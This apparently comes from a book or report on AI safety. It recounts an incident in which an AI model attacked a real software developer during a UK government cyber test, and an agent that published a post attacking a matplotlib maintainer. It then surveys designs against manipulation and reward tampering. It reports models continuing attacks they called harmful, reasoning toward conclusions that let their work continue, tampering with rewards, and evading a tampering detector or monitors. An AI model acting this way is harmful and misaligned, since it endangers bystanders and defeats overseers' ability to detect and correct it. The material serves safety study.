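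Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers this incident and three earlier break-ins by the company's models. It lists a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", or reaching whatever conclusion lets the work continue.

### Replaying the attack

In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Mythos 5 had called them "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study that replayed the incident without an internet connection, using AI models to simulate the responses to the agent's actions.

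Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary, because it can process only so much text at once. The researchers first removed misleading words such as "persona" from Mythos 5's summary. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet connection was real. In some replays, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

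With about four added statements, most of Mythos 5's answers began to acknowledge that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing a further attack as continuing.

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays despite this plain instruction, but the ban stopped most of the attacks that 16 statements of fact had failed to stop. This suggests that the lack of a ban mattered in July, although a ban at the start of a task might work differently from one that appears in a summary halfway through.

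The answers and the attacks came from separate replays. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that Mythos 5 did not admit the harm and then attack in every trial. The result is still troubling because the model had the same information in both cases and could evidently draw the right conclusion from it.

Other models showed a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued attacks that they said would harm a real person, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

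### Bad reasons for believing that nobody was real

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave poor reasons. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot or bait. But many human programmers use such assistants. In 17% of the answers, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a third party, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

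Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. An agent in a simulated network also has good reason to expect that most of what it meets is simulated. Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it worked, which suggests that the work was shaping its belief. But a simulator produced the responses in the replays, so some of the growing suspicion might have been justified.

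False beliefs can't explain all of the attacks, since Mythos 5 also continued when the summary contained repeated statements that the maintainer was real. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the replays that continued the attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Starting and stopping

Anthropic replayed the same run from several points, and the timing made a large difference. Bot Mutiny gives these figures for Mythos 5:

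| Start of the replay | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early, before the attack | The model's own reasoning noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The record showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

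These figures are consistent with AISI's. A model that stops in 5% of replays will go through 25 replays without stopping more than a quarter of the time.

Anthropic suggests that the attack gathers a kind of "momentum". That is plausible, but the two changes to the record differed in more than their timing. In the early replays, Anthropic put the concern into the model's own reasoning, while in the later ones it supplied evidence and left the model to draw the conclusion. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to make the same change at both points.

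AISI's results give some independent support for momentum. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges in which an agent had already failed several times and could choose to attack an unrelated outsider. In these challenges, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever went as far as delivering malicious code, yet all three often continued the July attack once it was under way. The comparison is rough because preparation also counted in the replays, but it suggests that testing whether a model will start an attack may not show whether it is willing to finish one.

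### Why newer models attacked less

The 100 challenges produced very different results for different models:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
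| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have delivered it. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

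Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models began the July attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI thinks the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the newer models' runs.

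The published evidence can't settle whether a model that suspected a test behaved well for that reason or would have refused anyway. Researchers could compare runs in which the same model did and didn't mention a test, although it might suspect one without writing that down. Anthropic's replays have a separate problem, because the newer models had to continue from a record that Mythos 5 had produced and might have been less willing to carry on with another model's plan than with their own.

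Mythos 5.1's results are a reason for caution about either explanation. The model almost never attacked in the 100 challenges, but it often continued the attack in AISI's replays of the July incident. Whatever improved didn't reliably make it stop an attack already under way.

### The matplotlib agent

Five months earlier, in February 2026, an AI agent had pressured a maintainer outside any test. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The project required a person to take responsibility for AI-written code and had reserved this task for human newcomers.

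The agent researched Shambaugh's work and published a blog post attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI, speculated that he felt threatened, and called him a hypocrite because he had made similar improvements. It also linked to the post in the discussion of its proposal. The agent later apologised. The project did not accept the code.

At first, nobody outside the project knew whether the agent had done this by itself. Its operator then anonymously came forward and called the project a social experiment. The operator said the agent ran on a schedule, found projects, wrote code and published blog posts with very little supervision. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh and said they had not read the post before it went up. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

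The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right. Nothing in the file called for attacks on individuals, but an agent that followed it could easily treat a rejection as a fight to win. The operator's account is hard to verify, and an anonymous person whose software has just defamed someone has an obvious motive to play down their part. If the account is accurate, the operator created the conditions for the attack but did not order it.

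The two cases share several causes. Both agents had open internet access, little or no live supervision, and no honest way to get their code accepted. Better code would not have helped the matplotlib agent, because the objection was to who had written it. But its code was apparently harmless, and it openly pressured Shambaugh through his reputation, whereas Mythos 5 tried to win approval by deception. The matplotlib agent's instructions also encouraged confrontation, so its case is weaker evidence that an agent will turn on people unprompted.

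### What AISI changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

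Most importantly, AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests, and has tightened control over what agents can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard there. These restrictions protect outsiders regardless of what a model believes about them or intends. They also make the tests less realistic, because human attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do.

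AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during each evaluation. Such a monitor would have had up to three days to intervene in July. But a monitor that relies on the agent's stated reasoning may miss a violation if that reasoning makes it look legitimate. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed a separate incident for this reason. In July, the agent was detected through its network traffic, which it could not explain away.

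The third change is to the design of the tests. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and it checks that the instructions are correct and that the intended route works. These checks should catch the fault that left some agents in July with no permitted way to succeed. They can't ensure that every agent is capable of following the intended route, and they would not have prevented the runs that went wrong even though the instructions were workable.

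## Proposals to keep the person out of the machine's reach

UK AISI's new limits on internet access keep an agent away from outsiders, much as bridge screens keep partners from seeing each other. But someone still has to read what the agent produces. Several researchers have therefore proposed designs in which the agent gains nothing by influencing that reader, or knows too little about people to influence them deliberately.

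### A room that ends the episode when it opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. It is based on Hutter's AIXI but is myopic, meaning it counts only the reward in the current episode.

The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

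The safety argument has four steps:

1. The agent chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed.
4. No change to the outside world can therefore increase the reward that the agent is trying to maximise.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and after 40 of them the agent persuades the operator to leave and put it in charge of a bank. The agent gets a reward of at most 40 for the episode, and controlling the bank adds nothing to that.

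The proposal works only if no signal can leave the room before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, one inside the other, with a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the boxes. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, explosives destroy the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues think a country or a large company could afford to build it.

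### What the agent has to believe

The argument describes how the room really works, but the agent acts on what it has learned about the room. It might learn that its reward is whatever the operator enters, or that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both beliefs predict every reward correctly. But an agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the cell.

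Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and an agent that believes the world is frozen sees nothing to gain from changing it.

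They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only "benign" models. In a benign model, the rewards of an episode don't depend on anything outside that the agent's actions in that episode have changed. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The models that the agent considers include a true one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
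- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

The assumption about memory is the weakest. To show that it can be tested, Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks, and found that tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks. But two tasks had 24 variables each, and one's network was 400 units wide while the other's was 1,600, so width is a rough guide at best. A harsher memory penalty also lowers the starting weight of the true model, which has to represent a room with a person in it, so the agent would presumably take longer to learn.

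The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it. No one could run BoMAI as described either, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

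### The operator can still be fooled

The operator both judges the agent's answers and gives the reward, and the sealed room does not protect the judgement or the reward from the agent's influence. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, the agent is rewarded for a convincing one, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise mistakes. A sealed room would not have helped the evaluators who accepted wrong answers about long passages.

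Cohen and colleagues accept this but consider it a fault that people can correct by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in to judge the next one, and then ask the agent in a new episode for the best argument against it, an idea borrowed from debate.

The paper's larger concern is that the agent could threaten the operator with harm outside the room. It argues that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer to threats but not to deception, since an operator who believes a faulty medicine works will willingly take the recipe outside. The agent gains nothing from the resulting harm, but it also had no reason to prevent it.

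BoMAI therefore mainly protects bystanders. An agent in this room could not have contacted the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted, and would have had no reason to. But users cannot give BoMAI tasks that need the internet or a second opinion from outside, or tasks whose results take longer than one episode to appear.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes, as a worst case, that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and tries to ensure that the oracle has no reason to give it.

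Their counterfactual oracle writes its answer before anyone knows which of two things will happen. Usually, the operators shut it down with a reward of 0 and then read the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody does.

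Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with fictional companies whose profits depend partly on the forecast. If a company would earn b when nobody sees the forecast, it earns 0.7b + 0.6p when the oracle publicly predicts p. For a company with b = 6, two forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Squared error if nobody reads it | Squared error if people read it |
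|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 20.25 | 0 |

An ordinary oracle, scored on forecasts that people have read, would score best by forecasting 10.5, the only forecast that comes true once people have read it. To be accurate, it would raise the company's profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, the profit if nobody reads the forecast. In the experiment, a small neural network's error fell to zero when predicting profits for unread forecasts, but the forecasts that people read stayed wrong.

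Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 10% discourages investors and comes true, while a forecast of 90% attracts them and also comes true. If an ordinary oracle is scored by squared error, the expected error of a self-fulfilling forecast p is p(1 − p), or 0.09 in both cases. Because the two forecasts score equally well, even a slight hidden preference in the oracle could decide the company's future. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because its answer can't affect the outcome used to score it.

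### Answers about a world without readers

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody will read it. Once someone does, that assumption is false, and the company forecast to earn 6 earns 7.8. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want forecasts that they can prove wrong by acting on them. A warning should therefore describe what would have happened without it.

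The more serious limitation is that people can ask only questions whose answers an automatic system can score without being manipulated. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes having the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so that no real answers are withheld.

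The counterfactual oracle is scored by a machine instead of a human judge, which protects the people who read its answers from being used to make those answers come true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the world in which people read the answer beside the one in which they don't. No arrow runs from the world with readers to the reward, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing them. But a forecast of a bank's collapse could still start a run on the bank, even though the run wouldn't increase the oracle's reward.

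Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People can read and score these answers, so they can ask about things that a machine can't judge, such as which research project looks most promising. But safe answers can combine into a dangerous message. Two oracles that each send 5 bits can together send any of 1,024 messages, so their operators have to score and shut down the first before they consult the second.

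### Leaving people out of the model

An agent that has learned nothing about people would also find it hard to manipulate them. In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask researchers to work more on AI systems without "human models", which are models of how people think, behave or judge. A model that predicts what people will approve of is one example.

Their main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system doesn't know what they find convincing. Suppose experts think an AI system's design for a city's transport network looks good. Their approval is good evidence that the design works, unless the system knows what convinces people and may have produced a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject.

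As an invented example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and experts approve 90% of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system learns what experts like, and they come to approve 60% of its bad designs, that chance falls to 60%.

The essay also argues that a system with an accurate model of people needs only a small fault to start using that model against them. The same fault could do less damage in a system without one. Leaving out the model doesn't protect people completely, because developers who keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the system may end up selecting one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not at every step of training.

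Keeping a system ignorant of people protects judges above all, but also opponents, since the laboratory programs that steered people's choices depended on models of those people. But it also makes the system much less useful. Even with a transport network, a system that knows nothing about people can't tell whether they will want to use it. Someone would have to turn every useful task into a precise specification that doesn't mention human wishes, and such specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. People may also have to give up close oversight of the system's reasoning, because it would teach the system about its overseers.

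The proposal seems infeasible for systems trained on human text. People wrote that text for other people, so a model that learns to predict it also learns what its writers believed and wanted. Deleting books on psychology would leave this information in the remaining text. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video.

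Avoiding human models is more realistic for narrow systems, such as a chess engine that learns only by playing itself. Even then, the designer has to check the whole training process for them. The robot hand of 2017 had no concept of its evaluators, but the reward function fitted to their choices was a human model under this definition, and training on it was enough for the robot to learn to fool them.

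### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. It would learn a great deal about people but, if the design works, would have no reason to influence them. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system could help scientists, check the actions that an AI agent proposes, and support research on more capable AI. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could make predictions for an imagined world in which it has no effect, much like the counterfactual oracle.

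Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design and a partly formal argument that it is safe. Their first step is to rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Most other text is recorded as something someone said, for example that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The predictor can then estimate whether a claim is true separately from whether people would make it. Flattery and threats in the data become behaviour for it to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue such text.

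The second step is called consequence-invariant training, in which developers fix the data in advance and score the predictor only on how well it accounts for that data. They may not reward or select a version because of what happened after people read its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, illustrates the danger of a predictor making its own predictions come true with the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil on purpose. A predictor scored only on fixed data can't improve its score this way.

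*From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that an oracle whose goal is to minimise future prediction errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate users into asking easier questions. Consequence-invariant training would not reward either. The remaining worry is that a goal of this kind could arise by accident during training, and the paper's central theorem addresses that possibility:

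P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by their distance from the ideal one, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and the paper argues that R and C are small without measuring them. It argues that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few predictors would do by chance. It also argues that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. This second claim is harder to assess, because training could favour dangerous predictors through some feature that happens to correlate with accuracy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network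 might contain a goal-seeking process that never shows up in its stated explanations.

### Deciding which answers to release

The 2026 design adds a guardrail, which uses the predictor to compare the odds of harm if people see an answer with the odds if they don't. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, revealing the figure would raise the odds about 42-fold, so the system would return no prediction.

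The design also treats self-fulfilling forecasts differently from the 2025 proposal. The predictor estimates what would happen after people read a given answer, and a separate program looks for an answer that would still be right after they read it. For the company in the earlier example, that answer is 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle's is 6. For the startup, several answers would still be right, and the program would choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

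Heitzig's proposal removes the oracle's choice of answer by having it report a range fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company, successive forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report 6 to 10.5. An investor may find such a wide range much less useful than a single number.

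### From a predictor to a working system

The predictor still has to be built. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. They don't want to start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned to imitate people, but they think retraining one could provide early evidence. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the project.

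According to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a predictor such as Scientist AI, used to filter prompts for a more powerful agent, can't reliably block every harmful one. The paper also questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the two are equally capable. *AI Safety* (2026) combines the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

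A Scientist AI protects the person whose reaction would otherwise be the reward, because a user's approval can't improve its score. Its developers give up the ability to improve it by selecting the versions that work best in use, as much of the industry does with its products. They also give up direct action, because the predictor only answers questions. *From AGI to ASI* expects economic pressure to favour autonomous agents anyway. Developers could build an agent around the predictor, but the safety theorem covers only the predictor, and the agent might again benefit from influencing people.

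## Approval that the agent cannot influence

Unlike a predictor, an agent that acts in the world usually needs a person to judge whether it acted well. Several research groups have therefore kept the human score and looked for ways to stop the agent from benefiting if it influences the person who gives it.

### A simulated world that contains its own reward

In most training simulators, the agent cannot tamper with its reward, because the reward arrives through a channel that nothing in the simulation can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel. An agent collects apples in a 3D environment, and movable blocks store the agent's feedback.

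Each store, called a register, has two blocks, and the agent's feedback is the distance between them along one axis. A program sets this distance at every step, but the agent can push or carry the blocks and so change the number it reads. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts every later one. The register represents a person, so moving a block corresponds to changing what that person wants or what they report.

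The researchers can measure the true score, which depends on the apples, and the gap between the number the program wrote and the number the agent read. The gap doesn't show whether the agent meant to tamper, since the agent may have bumped into a block by accident. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent.

### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) uses REALab to test a new training method based on approval, a person's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. Because the rating takes the future into account, the agent can be myopic and prefer the action with the highest rating at each step.

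Myopia doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the current rating. One remedy is to have the agent propose each action and wait for a rating before acting, but then someone must be available at every step. Decoupled approval aims for a similar effect without the wait:

1. The agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The person rates the other.
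4. Training makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent can either work or tamper. The person's honest rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the person rates the action that the agent takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that draws each action half the time faces four equally likely cases:

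| Action taken | Action rated | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

Working now receives an average rating of (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and tampering receives (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Tampering still inflates the ratings, but it inflates both equally, so working keeps the lead of 1 that it has without inflated ratings. If the agent tampers with probability q, the averages are 1 + 10q for working and 10q for tampering, so the lead is 1 however often it tampers.

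Uesato and colleagues prove the general result. Let k be the rated action, δ(k) its honest rating, and c the amount that the action taken adds to the rating. Let g(k) be the direction in which training adjusts the agent to make k more likely. The average adjustment is then proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws the two actions independently. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the corruption disappears from the average. The corruption can still distort individual adjustments, as in the last row of the table, so large corruptions may make learning slower and less steady.

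### Tampering that favours itself

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. This is unlikely to hold when a person gives the ratings. A chatbot that talks a user into a risky plan raises the user's opinion of that plan but not of the alternatives. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their assumption excludes them.

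In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the person is rating tampering. Working then averages 1 and tampering averages 10q, where q is the fraction of the time the agent tampers, so training favours working when q is below 10% and tampering when it is above. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method might remain safe if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but an agent that already tampered often would learn to do it more.

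Decoupling also makes the person's job harder, because they have to judge an action without seeing what it leads to.

### Results with the blocks

In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The agent could open the door by standing on a sensor, and taking the large apple ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the gap in a register exceeded 10 at any point. The researchers tested approval with Q-learning and with policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

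| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards outside the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent moves them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

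Much of the reduction in tampering appeared before decoupling was added. The ordinary agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples, whereas agents trained on approval alone tampered only when their route took them past a register. But the approval ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so these agents also had better information, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of myopia. Comparing approval-trained agents with and without decoupling is fairer. Their tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between training runs, so luck probably doesn't explain the drop with decoupling.

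The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the detector's penalties learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. That isn't exactly true in REALab, so the method can evidently tolerate some departure from the assumption. But a person can come to favor one particular action, which REALab's blocks can't do.

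### Agents with no reason to avoid correction

Everitt and colleagues approach the problem through how the agent evaluates its plans. They return to their rocks-and-diamonds game, where the agent starts out wrongly rewarded for rocks, and work out what an ideal agent would do under several remedies:

| What the agent maximises | What it does in the game |
|---|---|
| Its current reward function, allowing for how a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
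| Its current reward function, planning as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| The user's real wishes, with feedback as evidence of them | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe routine | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, because it still judges the result by the old one. But if the function rewards collecting rocks and the agent foresees that a correction would make it stop, it has a reason to prevent the correction. Planning as if the function will never change removes that reason.

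An agent that tries to learn the user's real wishes needs a model of how feedback relates to those wishes, including feedback from a user it has manipulated. Designers have to supply this model because the agent never observes the wishes directly. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. It might also interrogate the user forcefully to learn more. The safe-routine remedy doesn't need this model, but it may lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction that would not have happened under the routine.

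These are deductions about ideal agents, not experimental results, and they depend on assumptions that may fail. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Ignoring gains that run through a person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent is then trained to value an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

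value of action a = U(a, Z₀)

Here U is the total reward, and Z₀ is the state the delicate part would have been in if the agent had taken a default action.

They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent calculates the value of the short route as though the person were still on the path. Pushing them therefore gains it nothing, and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

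Decoupled approval is a special case in which the delicate part is the process that produces the rating. Another special case is a recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of its original users.

An agent with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed their change with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the remaining influence does little harm, which is difficult to prove in advance.

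The designer has to specify the forbidden path by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, deciding which parts are delicate, choosing a default action and estimating what would have followed from it. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate for effects beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

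Deciding what to mark as delicate is especially hard when the agent is a chatbot. A good explanation helps a user by changing what they believe, but a persuasive lie also changes what they believe. If the designer marks all of the user's beliefs as delicate, the chatbot gets no credit for teaching. To forbid only the lie, the designer has to say which changes of belief are legitimate, which is the kind of judgement the method was meant to avoid.

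### Approval one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that doesn't require a diagram of the person. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking. In the paper, reward hacking includes both specification gaming and reward tampering. A hack is multi-step if at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and none is enough alone.

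Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA: r₁ + approval₁

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

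Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that simple and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and that the code then earns 1 point if the tests are simple and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training counts both scores, so it favours simple tests by 2 points to 1.6. MONA counts only the 1 point for the tests, so it favours neither kind, even though the checking model doesn't detect the gaps in the simple tests.

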